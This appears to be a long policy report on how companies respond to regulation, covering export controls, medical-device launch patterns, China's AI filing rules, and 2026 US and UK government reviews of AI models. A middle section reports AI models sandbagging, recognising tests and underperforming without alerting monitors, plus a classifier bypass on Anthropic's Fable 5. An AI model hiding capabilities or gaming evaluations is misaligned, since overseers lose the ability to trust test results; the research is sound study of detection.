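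American officials rewrote the rule just over a year after introducing it, largely because the slower links in Nvidia's A800 and H800 had done too little to limit what the chips could do. In December 2023 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned that if companies redesigned chips around a limit in ways that still enabled China to do AI, she would control those chips "the very next day." Because the government had written the rule badly, China received chips that officials had meant to keep from it, though it would be unfair to accuse Nvidia of breaking the rule.

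These histories can't establish how common such responses are. They are well known partly because a company sold something that outsiders could compare with the rule, which isn't possible when a company quietly abandons a product. The Council learned only from companies themselves that the prospect of export review had stopped some of them from creating certain encryption products, and it could not count those products. Patent records include some of the work that companies abandoned after the war, but not the inventions that nobody tried to patent. A list of AI models that developers released in weaker form would likewise miss any they decided not to train.

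## Comparisons of where developers launch first

A company that doesn't want to change its product for one regulator can sometimes sell it in a place with a different regulator. Medical devices are the best-studied example, because for many years Europe let companies sell risky devices with much less evidence than the FDA required. AI developers also launch products in some countries before others, but usually for reasons that have little to do with dangerous capabilities.

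### Stents in Europe and the United States

A coronary stent is a small tube that holds open a narrowed heart artery. To sell one in the United States, a company has to show the FDA that the stent is safe and effective, which often takes a large randomized trial. In Europe, the company only had to show that the stent was safe, and a private organization called a notified body certified it.

*Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) compares the stents that American and European hospitals used from 2004 to 2013. European doctors had 39 stents to choose from on average, and American doctors had 11. When a stent reached both markets, Europeans got it 10 months earlier. About 81% of the stents sold in Europe never reached the United States, but those stents made up only 23% of the ones European doctors used, so the extra choice was worth less than the number of stents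 suggests.

European doctors also had less published evidence about the stents they implanted. Published clinical trials existed for 20% of the stents sold only in Europe, compared with 85% of those the FDA had approved. The trials averaged 280 patients for Europe-only stents and 1,313 for FDA-approved stents.

Grennan and Town tested whether the missing information mattered by looking at stents that were already on sale in Europe while their makers ran trials for the FDA. At first, European hospitals' use of these stents fluctuated about as much as their use of other stents. Use of the stents in trials then rose and became steadier, while use of the others did neither. This suggests that European doctors were learning from the American trials. They seem to have learned almost nothing from their own experience, probably because nobody systematically linked stents to patients' outcomes.

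Grennan and Town estimate that Europe would have done best by requiring trials at least 16 to 17 months longer than it did, which is close to American policy. They also estimate that Europeans would have been 6.4% worse off if the United States had adopted the European standard. Europe's looser rules worked as well as they did partly because some companies went on to meet the stricter American ones.

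The two systems had the same safety standard, so the study measures the value of knowing how well a stent works. It doesn't cover what happens when a company picks a country with weaker safety rules, which is the greater worry for AI.

### Certifiers competing for a fake hip

European device makers could also choose their certifier, known as a notified body, and they paid its fees. In 2012 the British publications the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph investigated how this affected standards. Their reporters invented an all-metal hip implant modeled on one that its maker had recalled worldwide, and approached 14 notified bodies in five countries, according to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012). They stated in the application that tests had found potentially toxic levels of metal in the body, Medindia reported.

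Certifiers in Slovakia and the Czech Republic provisionally approved the implant anyway. One representative said they were on the manufacturer's side, not the patients', according to Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation*. Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business* reports that the Telegraph accused certifiers of advising on how to pass off products made elsewhere as local ones. Cohen (2012) went to an office in Seoul in search of a certificate, as described in *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval*.

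An undercover investigation like this can't establish how many certifiers were lenient. But a manufacturer needed only one lenient certifier, because a certificate from any notified body let it sell throughout the EU. If governments license private examiners for AI, as in the market that Bova and colleagues modeled, letting developers choose their own examiner would create the same problem.

### The shift to launching in America first

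The EU adopted stricter device rules in 2017 and began applying them in 2021. In *IVDR & MDR Survey Results 2024* (2024), MedTech Europe, the manufacturers' trade association, asked 138 device makers where they preferred to launch first, before and after the change. Slides on the European Commission's website give the answers in more detail.

| Preferred first market | Large companies, before | Large companies, after | Small companies, before | Small companies, after |
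|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 72% | 39% | 77% | 58% |
| United States | 14% | 44% | 13% | 23% |
| Elsewhere, including Britain | 14% | 17% | 9% | 19% |

MedTech Europe describes the EU's losses as 33% and 19%, but these are percentage points, and the share of large companies that preferred the EU actually fell by almost half. The survey recorded stated preferences, not actual launches. Both the association and its respondents wanted cheaper and faster certification, so they had some reason to exaggerate.

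A separate survey of more than 100 executives found that 89% of companies planned to give priority to American approval. UCLA Biodesign, a university program, conducted the survey, and the consultancy BCG helped design it and prepared the report, according to Johnson, McCaney and colleagues in *For Cutting-Edge Innovations, the US Pulls Ahead of the EU*. They don't say who paid for it. They attribute the shift toward the US to improvements at the FDA as well as the new European rules, and they also mention Brexit and pressure on prices, so stricter review can't explain the whole shift.

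The review process itself, and not just the standard of proof, seems to have deterred some developers from launching in Europe. MedTech Europe's respondents said that certifying a device's technical file took almost 22 months on average, and that reviewing the documents took only about half of that time. In disputes over clinical evidence, their most common obstacle was not knowing what evidence the certifier expected. Stern found that clear FDA instructions shortened reviews, which suggests that Europe could win back some launches without lowering its standard.

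Where companies launch first also depends on factors that regulators don't control. By May 2025, politics and economic conditions in the United States were making some device makers reconsider launching there first, according to *Euro Convergence* (Al-Faruque, 2025), a report from an industry conference.

### China's filing system

Since August 2023, China has required a security assessment and an algorithm filing for public AI services that could influence opinion or mobilize people. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) exempt organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A Chinese company can therefore use a model internally, or offer it only to users abroad, without filing under these rules.

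To launch publicly in China, a company has to produce a safety report of more than 100 pages and a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms, according to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*. The review usually takes two to five months, and a rejected company may have to wait up to a year in total. Some small companies hire agents to prepare the paperwork. Agents quoted roughly $2,000 to $11,000 to a ChinaTalk reporter posing as a student founder, and one offered a refund if the application failed. Filing may also benefit a company, because some Chinese cities require it for grants and subsidized computing.

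Companies can also reduce the burden by building on a model that has already passed review. According to AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a company that develops or fine-tunes its own model needs a full filing, while one that uses a filed model directly needs only a lighter registration. By June 30, 2026, the government had recorded 988 full filings and 598 registrations. The lighter requirement gives small companies a reason not to modify the models they use.

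Developers also use agencies to coach their chatbots for a 2,000-question exam. A model must refuse at least 95% of the exam's prompts meant to draw out politically sensitive content, according to TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report.

A model can pass review even if it has learned forbidden material. China's official standard requires developers to filter illegal material out of their training data at several stages, according to ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*. But Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) found in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* that companies also relied on filters outside the model. In March 2025 they asked five popular chatbots 80 sensitive questions, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. Some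 filters blocked the question before the model could answer. Others acted after the model had begun to reply, and sometimes a nearly complete answer reached the user's computer but the browser didn't display it.

All of this concerns political and social content. ChinaTalk reports that Chinese regulators rarely emphasize biological or chemical weapons or the risk of losing control of AI, and that officials have reacted little to leading developers' weak results on safety tests for these risks. China's system provides good evidence of how companies adapt to mandatory filing, but very little evidence of whether they would hide a dangerous capability.

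### Companion features withdrawn in July 2026

Chinese rules issued in April 2026 led directly to the removal of a capability from popular products. The rules cover AI services that imitate a human personality and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. According to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*, providers must not encourage emotional dependence or offer minors a virtual partner or relative. They must assess a service's safety at launch and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, and app stores must check that providers have filed the assessment. Ordinary work assistants and customer service bots are exempt.

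On July 15, the day the rules took effect, ByteDance and Alibaba shut down user-created companions in their main AI apps, Doubao and Qwen, which had about 345 million and 166 million monthly users in March. Tencent had removed a similar feature on June 30. *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* (Lv, 2026) reports that both companies blamed uncertainty about the rules and that regulators had not yet published detailed standards.

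These withdrawals are hard to explain without the rule. Three rivals dropped a popular feature within about two weeks, two of them on the day the rule took effect, and users were furious. The companies also gave up more than the rule required, since it still allows companions for adults. In the 1990s, unclear export rules similarly led some American software companies to leave encryption out altogether.

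However, the companies removed a product feature, and the underlying models can probably still do what it did. ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its separate companion app. Just Security found that Maoxiang's privacy policy said only that the app "may" verify ages, and that smaller companion apps kept running. Users can also treat a general assistant as a confidant. Analysts told Lv that other companies might move risky features into standalone apps too. That could make those features easier to supervise, but users who switch to a less careful company's app would be less protected.

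### AI products held back from the EU

European users sometimes wait longer than Americans for AI products. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* compares release dates in the US, the EU and the UK. About 11% of advanced language model releases reached the EU late or not at all, according to Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*. Meta had the highest rate, with about 26% of its releases delayed or withheld in the EU and 15% in Britain. Delays have generally become less common. GovAI suggests that companies have become better at complying, or that regulators have clarified how privacy law applies to chatbots.

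Privacy law seems to explain more of these delays than safety law does. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was the highest-ranked model at its release. According to GovAI's data, Europeans waited 71 days to use it in Anthropic's own web app, but European software developers could build on it from the same day as Americans. A company worried about a European rule on dangerous capabilities would have had little reason to keep the model from consumers while selling it to software developers.

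In June 2026, Apple announced in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* that it would leave its new AI assistant off European iPhones and iPads. It blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law that requires it to open parts of its phone and tablet software to rivals. Apple had proposed a system, to be introduced gradually over 18 months, that would give competing assistants access to the same features, but the European Commission rejected the plan, according to The Next Web's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*. A Commission spokesperson replied that Apple was "simply unable" to develop a solution that met European privacy and security standards, Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* reports.

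Apple still planned to offer the assistant on Macs in Europe, which those DMA requirements don't cover. If the company had been avoiding a safety review of the AI itself, it would presumably have held back the Mac version too.

Launch delays that companies attribute to safety law are harder to find. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) linked Apple's delay to the Digital Markets Act, Meta's to the General Data Protection Regulation (the EU's privacy law), and OpenAI's to the AI Act. The AI Act is the closest of the three to a safety law, but none of its substantive duties applied yet. OpenAI may have been preparing for them, or the new law may have been a convenient explanation.

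Companies sometimes respond to European rules by changing their practices rather than staying away. X, the social media company, agreed to stop training its Grok model on Europeans' public posts after the Irish privacy regulator took it to court, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*.

Safety rules may matter more from now on. On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to evaluate the most general AI models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). GovAI's study came out before then, so it can't show how developers respond to those powers.

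### How easily AI developers can move

A developer can easily launch an online service in one country and not in another, and Apple's plan treated even two devices in the same place differently. Paz predicted that AI companies facing regulation would shift activity across national boundaries, and they clearly can shift launches.

The rest of an AI company is much harder to move. Its researchers have homes and visas, its data centers take years to build, and its government may be both a major customer and a source of legal trouble. An American developer that moved abroad would also risk becoming a foreign buyer under US chip controls. Launching abroad first wouldn't have helped Anthropic in June, because export controls specifically restrict foreign access. A developer also doesn't fully control the order in which governments test its model, since the US government has asked to test before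 the British government.

A developer can avoid a rule triggered by a local launch by giving up local customers. It would have to move much more of its business to escape a rule triggered by training a model or by being an American company.

When a developer stays out of a market, people there also avoid some harms but not others. A companion app that never launches in France can't make French teenagers dependent on it, but a criminal in another country could still use a model unavailable in France to break into a French hospital's computers. A country with strict review could therefore lose access to a model with dangerous capabilities and still face much of the risk.

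Strong evidence of jurisdiction shopping over dangerous capabilities would come from comparing launches across models as well as countries. Suppose a developer had always launched its models in America and Europe on the same day. After August 2026, it starts releasing the models that are best at hacking three months later in Europe, to both consumers and programmers, while still launching its weaker models in both places on the same day. Privacy and competition law would not easily explain that pattern. Internal emails in which employees compared the two governments' tests would strengthen the case.

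There appears to be no evidence that AI developers launch first in other countries to avoid government review for dangerous capabilities. This is only weak reassurance, because developers have had few differences between countries to exploit. China's review is mostly about political content, the EU's enforcement powers date only from August 2026, and American and British testing is nominally voluntary. Medical device makers changed their preferences about where to launch first after Europe had made approval much more expensive, and no government has yet imposed a comparable burden on AI developers because of dangerous capabilities.

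## Experiments on AI models that score below their ability

Governments that test AI models themselves don't have to rely on the developer's figures, but their results can still mislead if a model performs below its ability. Experiments have shown that a model can score low on a test for a dangerous capability while keeping that capability. The researchers caused this deliberately, so their results show that concealment is possible, not that any developer has hidden a capability from a government reviewer.

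The best-known early demonstration, *AI Sandbagging* (2025) by van der Weij and colleagues, is now mostly of historical interest because it used GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are several generations old. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, says that Astra could underperform on request without alerting monitors built to detect this.

Models have also shown a few signs of sandbagging, though only in artificial settings. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed in tests to avoid losing some of its abilities. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, reproduce a transcript in which Claude 3.7 read that a high score on a biology test would prevent its release. The model planned to give some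 wrong answers, then reasoned that the test might really be about its ethics, and answered correctly. According to *White Box Control at UK AISI*, UK AISI searched the records of its past tests and found no sandbagging. But it was looking for overt signs, so it could have missed a model that hid its ability well.

### UK AISI's detection exercise

In December 2025, UK AISI published a more demanding test of its examiners, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models, and another tried to work out which were underperforming and on which tests. The tests covered reasoning, programming, hacking, graduate-level science and tic-tac-toe.

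The first team altered two of the models and had to prove that each still had the ability by showing that it could score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test. The other three models were honest, but the team gave two of them odd, harmless habits, such as switching languages mid-answer.

The examiners had 160 person-hours to study the models without changing them, then another 80 in which they could also train the models further. They got no feedback between the two rounds. The table shows how likely they thought each model was to be underperforming.

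| Model | Actually underperforming? | First round | Second round, with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes, on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes, on hacking only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

In the first round, the examiners correctly identified Oak as altered but missed Cedar, the other altered model, which they called "the only model that should be deployed." They also wrongly accused all three honest models. In the second round, they caught Cedar but missed Oak, and they cleared Maple but still accused the other two honest models.

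Yew was a copy of the small model that the examiners were using as a trusted comparison, but padded to look larger. The examiners expected a larger model to do better than the small one, so they found Yew's failures suspicious.

Five models and one team of examiners are too few to establish an error rate. The scoring rules also rewarded extreme estimates, so the examiners may have sounded more certain than they were. In some ways a government reviewer would have an easier job, because it could compare a new model with its predecessor and question the company's staff. But the first team wasn't allowed to train its models to defeat detectors that read their internal activity, and a dishonest developer wouldn't follow that rule. Taylor and colleagues consider their altered models representative of those a malicious developer would make, and possibly harder to detect than models that start sandbagging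 by accident.

False alarms are a serious problem if most developers are honest. Suppose examiners catch 90% of altered models and wrongly flag 10% of unaltered ones, which is much better than this team did. If 10 of 200 models are altered, the examiners would correctly flag 9 and wrongly flag 19.

### How the results depended on access

In the first round, the examiners relied mainly on the models' answers, which misled them. Cedar's mistakes looked ordinary. An automated tool flagged Baobab as possibly aiming for a middling score because it had answered 49.9% of the science questions correctly. The examiners also tried sixteen unusual sets of instructions, including Bible verses, to see whether any produced a suspicious improvement, but honest models often improved as much as the altered ones.

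Other checks that use only a model's answers have similar weaknesses. Examiners can ask a model whether it is sandbagging, but *Did You Lie?* (2026) found that an ordinary Llama model from Meta wrongly confessed on 3 of 11 such questions, and a smaller one on 6. Psychologists look for scores below chance to catch people who fake an impairment. Someone who can't answer a four-option test should still get about 25 questions out of 100 right by guessing, so a score of 5 suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this method on small models told to underperform and found no such low scores. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) looked for a different pattern in the answers, but warns that a sophisticated model could imitate a normal one.

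Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which can reveal that a mistake was deliberate, but this evidence may be becoming less reliable. OpenAI measured how well models follow instructions about the form or content of their written reasoning. For reasoning of similar length, Astra succeeded 61% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16% and GPT-5.5 2%. In 2025, Taylor and colleagues thought that the models of the time probably couldn't sandbag undetected without special training. Astra's success against OpenAI's monitors makes that less reassuring, although OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal complex reasoning inside unrelated text.

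Examiners did better when they could look inside the models. Their probes, simple programs trained to recognize internal signs of deception, flagged Cedar on many tests. But some of the harmless habits also set off the probes, and the examiners didn't trust the probes enough to act on the results. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) adjusted the internal activity of small open-weight models as they ran. This recovered the hidden ability in 28 of 33 runs, typically regaining 96% of the lost performance. It failed on another type of altered model, which needed a second method. Both methods required the researchers to already know how to make the model answer honestly, and a reviewer who knew that would have little need for either method.

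Extra training was the most effective approach. The examiners trained Cedar on a single correct answer from a test and then ran the test again, which restored its full performance. They ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking test. Researchers did so afterwards, and Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points.

However, the same training also raised some honest models' scores. Baobab gained 10 points on the science test, and the trusted comparison model gained 10 on part of the reasoning test. Removing sandbagging was therefore easier than proving it had occurred. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models this way before dangerous-capability tests, whether or not anyone suspects them of sandbagging. A reviewer who mainly wants to know how dangerous a model is could do the same and leave the question of blame for later.

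This remedy requires correct examples from the test examiners care about, since training Oak on reasoning and programming did not improve its hacking score. Such examples are hard to produce for open-ended work such as scientific research. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* adds that copying human examples could limit a model's performance if it works best in ways that people don't. On one set of research tasks, for example, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. UK AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* also points out that the promising methods require deeper access than outside examiners often get.

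### Low scores with no intent behind them

Baobab's extra 10 points on the science test are an example of under-elicitation. Nobody had trained Baobab to do badly at science, but the original test understated what it could do with a little help. In an informal commentary on the exercise, Taylor and Bloom concede that their altered models weren't different enough from ordinary under-elicited ones. Both kinds do better under some condition that the examiner hasn't found.

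Before training, Oak scored about 13 points below its actual hacking ability. Training raised its score by 35 points, so the gain included new ability as well as hidden ability. An examiner who took the whole gain as evidence of concealment would have greatly overestimated how much Oak had concealed.

Under-elicitation has many causes besides rushed testing. A model may avoid a task because it seems harmful, or do it the way a typical person would when it could do better. The examiner's choices also affect the score. When METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's frequent attempts to cheat. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that unless testers explain how they tried to bring out a model's abilities, a claim about those abilities is only a claim about one test setup.

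A score alone therefore can't distinguish sandbagging from under-elicitation. *Propensities Please* (2026) notes that the model's true ability may be unknown. Even if further testing establishes that ability, the gap between the two scores doesn't show why the first was low. To show that a developer intended the low score, a reviewer would need other evidence, such as training records, the company's own earlier scores or employee testimony.

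### Volkswagen and the idea of a defeat device

Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognized laboratory tests, so repeating those tests would have produced the same good result. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the cars' higher emissions by measuring them on the road, and in 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of breaking the law.

Other companies have built products that behave differently in tests. Kovařík and colleagues mention smartphones that speed up during common benchmarks, and HP printers that accepted third-party ink cartridges during testing but rejected them after a software update timed to take effect months later.

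Emissions law calls Volkswagen's software a defeat device. Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, proposes applying the idea to AI. An AI system would contain a defeat device if it met three conditions:

1. Something about the input distinguishes a test from ordinary use.
2. The system's behavior changes with that feature, and neither the system nor its operator has declared this.
3. As a result, the system does better by the test's stated standard than it does in ordinary use.

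A low score on a dangerous-capability test can be the better result if it wins approval. A model that openly refuses to help with hacking has no defeat device, because it isn't concealing anything. To find a defeat device, Ferrara suggests changing the possible clues that the model is being tested one at a time, such as the format of the question or the apparent identity of the user, and watching for a sharp change in behavior.

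The definition ignores intent, so it covers both developer sandbagging and model sandbagging, and a regulator wouldn't have to prove what managers knew. But it may also cover some innocent cases. Suppose a model is much better at hacking when it has certain software tools, which customers usually supply but the official testers don't. This is ordinary under-elicitation, but it could meet all three conditions of the definition if they are read literally. A law based on the definition would need to exclude such cases, perhaps by requiring developers to tell examiners which tools and settings work best.

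Passing a test is much weaker evidence that a system is safe if the system can recognize the test. In an example from Kovařík and colleagues, a coding assistant has a 50% chance of being a saboteur. If a saboteur would spoil 1% of its work at random, passing 1,000 tests reduces that chance to less than 1 in 20,000. But a saboteur that could always recognize a test would behave well until the testing was over, so it would pass every time and the chance would still be 50%.

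The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), warns that dangerous capabilities could go undetected because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. OpenAI reports that when Apollo Research tested Astra at its highest reasoning setting, the model mentioned being evaluated in about half of its samples. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehavior was not substantial evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

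Road tests exposed the problem with Volkswagen's cars after they were already in use. The closest equivalent for AI is to compare a model's official results with what customers get it to do. This is practical for measuring a model's ability to find software flaws, but it would reveal much less about its ability to help with pathogens, because few honest customers ask for that. A government also can't make this comparison before release unless selected users already have the model.

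### The Llama 4 leaderboard case

A developer can also submit one version of a model for testing and release another. In April 2025, Meta entered a model called "Llama-4 Maverick Experimental" on LMArena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by head-to-head comparisons. It briefly ranked second. Ferrara recounts that Meta released a different version of Llama 4 Maverick to the public. LMArena said Meta hadn't interpreted its rules the way LMArena expected. It published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and tightened its policies.

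The tested version looked better than the released one, which is the opposite of sandbagging, and LMArena is not a government reviewer. But a developer that wanted a low score could similarly submit a weaker model than the one it releases. A reviewer could guard against this by buying access as an ordinary customer after release and repeating the tests. That wouldn't work for a model the company uses only internally, since there would be no public version to test.

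## The record of US and UK government reviews of AI models

Experiments can show that a developer could hide a model's abilities, but the only evidence of how developers actually respond to government review is the short record of past reviews. British and American examiners have tested models by agreement with developers for a few years and have published only part of what they found. Most of the useful evidence comes from 2026, when the US government intervened repeatedly and developers had to respond in public.

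### Testing by agreement before 2026

Britain set up UK AISI in 2023, and leading developers have since let it test many of their models before release, though the law did not require them to. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking an international safety pledge by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without details of its safety tests. UK AISI had no power to delay the release, and according to TIME magazine, Google shared the model with it only afterward.

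CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from its parent agency, NIST. Some covered advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers often gave CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that examiners could measure capabilities that full safeguards might hide. That concession is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers routinely try to make their models look weak. But the announcement didn't name the models or give any results, so outsiders can't use it to compare CAISI's scores with the developers' own.

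### Mythos and the agreements of May

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It kept the model from the public and gave it to selected organizations through a program called Project Glasswing, so they could repair their systems first. This staged release seems to have begun as Anthropic's own idea.

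*Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, reports that government officials vetoed some of the plans to give more organizations access. Anthropic later wrote that it had worked closely with several agencies on the government's new approach for the ten weeks up to June 30, which would put the start at about April 21.

CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5. CAISI also renegotiated its older agreements to fit the administration's priorities. The agreements allow testing in classified facilities and let examiners from other agencies take part. Hale reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026) that Meta had not signed by late June and that the White House was pressing it to do so.

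### The order of June 2

President Trump put off signing an earlier draft of Executive Order 14409 on May 21, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders, according to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026). The draft gave the government 90 days of access, which some in the industry had wanted to cut to 14, according to an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order Trump signed on June 2 gives it 30 days. Pompilio noted in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) that the text was otherwise nearly identical to a leaked draft.

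Developers also respond to a review by lobbying over its terms, and here the lobbying seems to have worked. Sacks called the shorter window a "game changer" because companies could comply without delaying their releases. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who thought the order a mistake, considered it a very small concession. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, which quotes both men, says 90 days is longer than an entire product cycle. If so, shortening the window mattered a good deal.

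Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is developing counts as a covered frontier model. If it does, the developer can give the government early access and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model next. The director of the NSA uses classified tests to decide which models qualify.

The order, as published in the Federal Register, provides that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing. This is narrower than Sacks's claim that the order expressly forbids a licensing regime. Agencies can still use powers they have under other laws, and one did so ten days later.

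### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9 Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and had strict safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Glasswing partners, for defensive work.

Fable's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards before launch. None found a universal bypass, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

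On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that users could get around the safeguards. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, was answering the administration's request for feedback, according to a person familiar with the company's discussions who spoke to Politico (Cai and Haslett, 2026, *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*). Jassy was one of several technology leaders who raised concerns that week, according to *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (The Straits Times, 2026). Senior officials then spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

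On June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive requiring it to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both versions for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the directive as the first known American use of export controls of its kind.

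The government and Anthropic explain the directive differently. Officials told Politico that Anthropic had assured them Fable was safe, but that they began to doubt this soon after the release. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the problem, which had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). This account implies that Anthropic could have avoided the controls by taking the report more seriously.

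Anthropic replied that the government's letter contained no details and that officials had orally described only one narrow bypass. The bypass amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The flaws it found were minor and already known, and other public models could also find them. Anthropic had warned at launch that some narrow bypasses were inevitable. It argued that if the government recalled every model that had one, developers would have to stop releasing new models.

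Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reports that Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. The June 12 statement did not mention this code. Anthropic added that every other model it tried, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

If those tests are right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing. But officials probably didn't have the full results on June 12. They had a report that safeguards Anthropic had vouched for could fail, on a model whose less restricted version Anthropic itself described as better at hacking than any other model. Officials had reason to worry that one bypass meant there were more, but sending a letter that gave no reasons was much harder to justify, because a developer can't fix a fault that hasn't been properly described to it.

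Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, found both versions extraordinarily strong. On June 26 the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organizations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day after 19 days offline.

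Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. "Approve" is an odd word for a voluntary program. Anthropic promised to give government examiners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with the examiners, provide computing power for their research, and tell them quickly about serious safeguard bypasses.

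### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were offline, OpenAI showed officials its plans for GPT-5.6 and the model's abilities. The officials requested a limited launch, which began on June 26, and OpenAI told them which partners were taking part. The Center for American Progress cites an Axios report that the administration gave OpenAI the go-ahead for a broad release on July 8. The request therefore seems to have delayed the general launch by at least 12 days.

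The government had no public standard for GPT-5.6 to meet. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico the process was an "opaque, almost vibes-based system," according to the business news site PYMNTS. He complained that officials had dismissed the risks and so had not hired the experts they now needed.

### The August framework and its exemption for open models

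The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House announced it had met the deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Outsiders know about the framework mostly from people who described it to reporters around the time of an August 4 meeting between officials and technology companies.

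By those accounts, the framework covers closed American models whose benchmark results show state-of-the-art hacking ability, and exempts open-weight models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would probably have to take part, while Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not, according to the Wall Street Journal report *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026). Industry executives thought skipping even a voluntary review would be risky, especially if someone later raised a safety concern. OpenAI had delayed its latest products while officials finished the framework.

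The exemption has a practical defense. Open models did not yet match the best closed ones, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett noted in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026), and the administration was anxious not to lose ground to China. As a safety rule, though, the exemption looks backwards, because a release that the developer can't undo deserves more scrutiny beforehand. Anthropic could switch Fable off within hours, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and its users can strip out the safeguards.

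Because of the exemption, whether a model triggers review depends on how the company distributes it as well as on what it can do. Alcatel avoided American satellite rules by buying parts elsewhere, without making the satellite less capable. A developer could similarly avoid this review by publishing its model's weights. It would then lose much of its control over who uses and sells the model, so a company with a clear lead probably wouldn't do it. But a company already considering an open release now has one more reason to choose it.

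### Who tests first

On September 22 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, a senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems first and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report.

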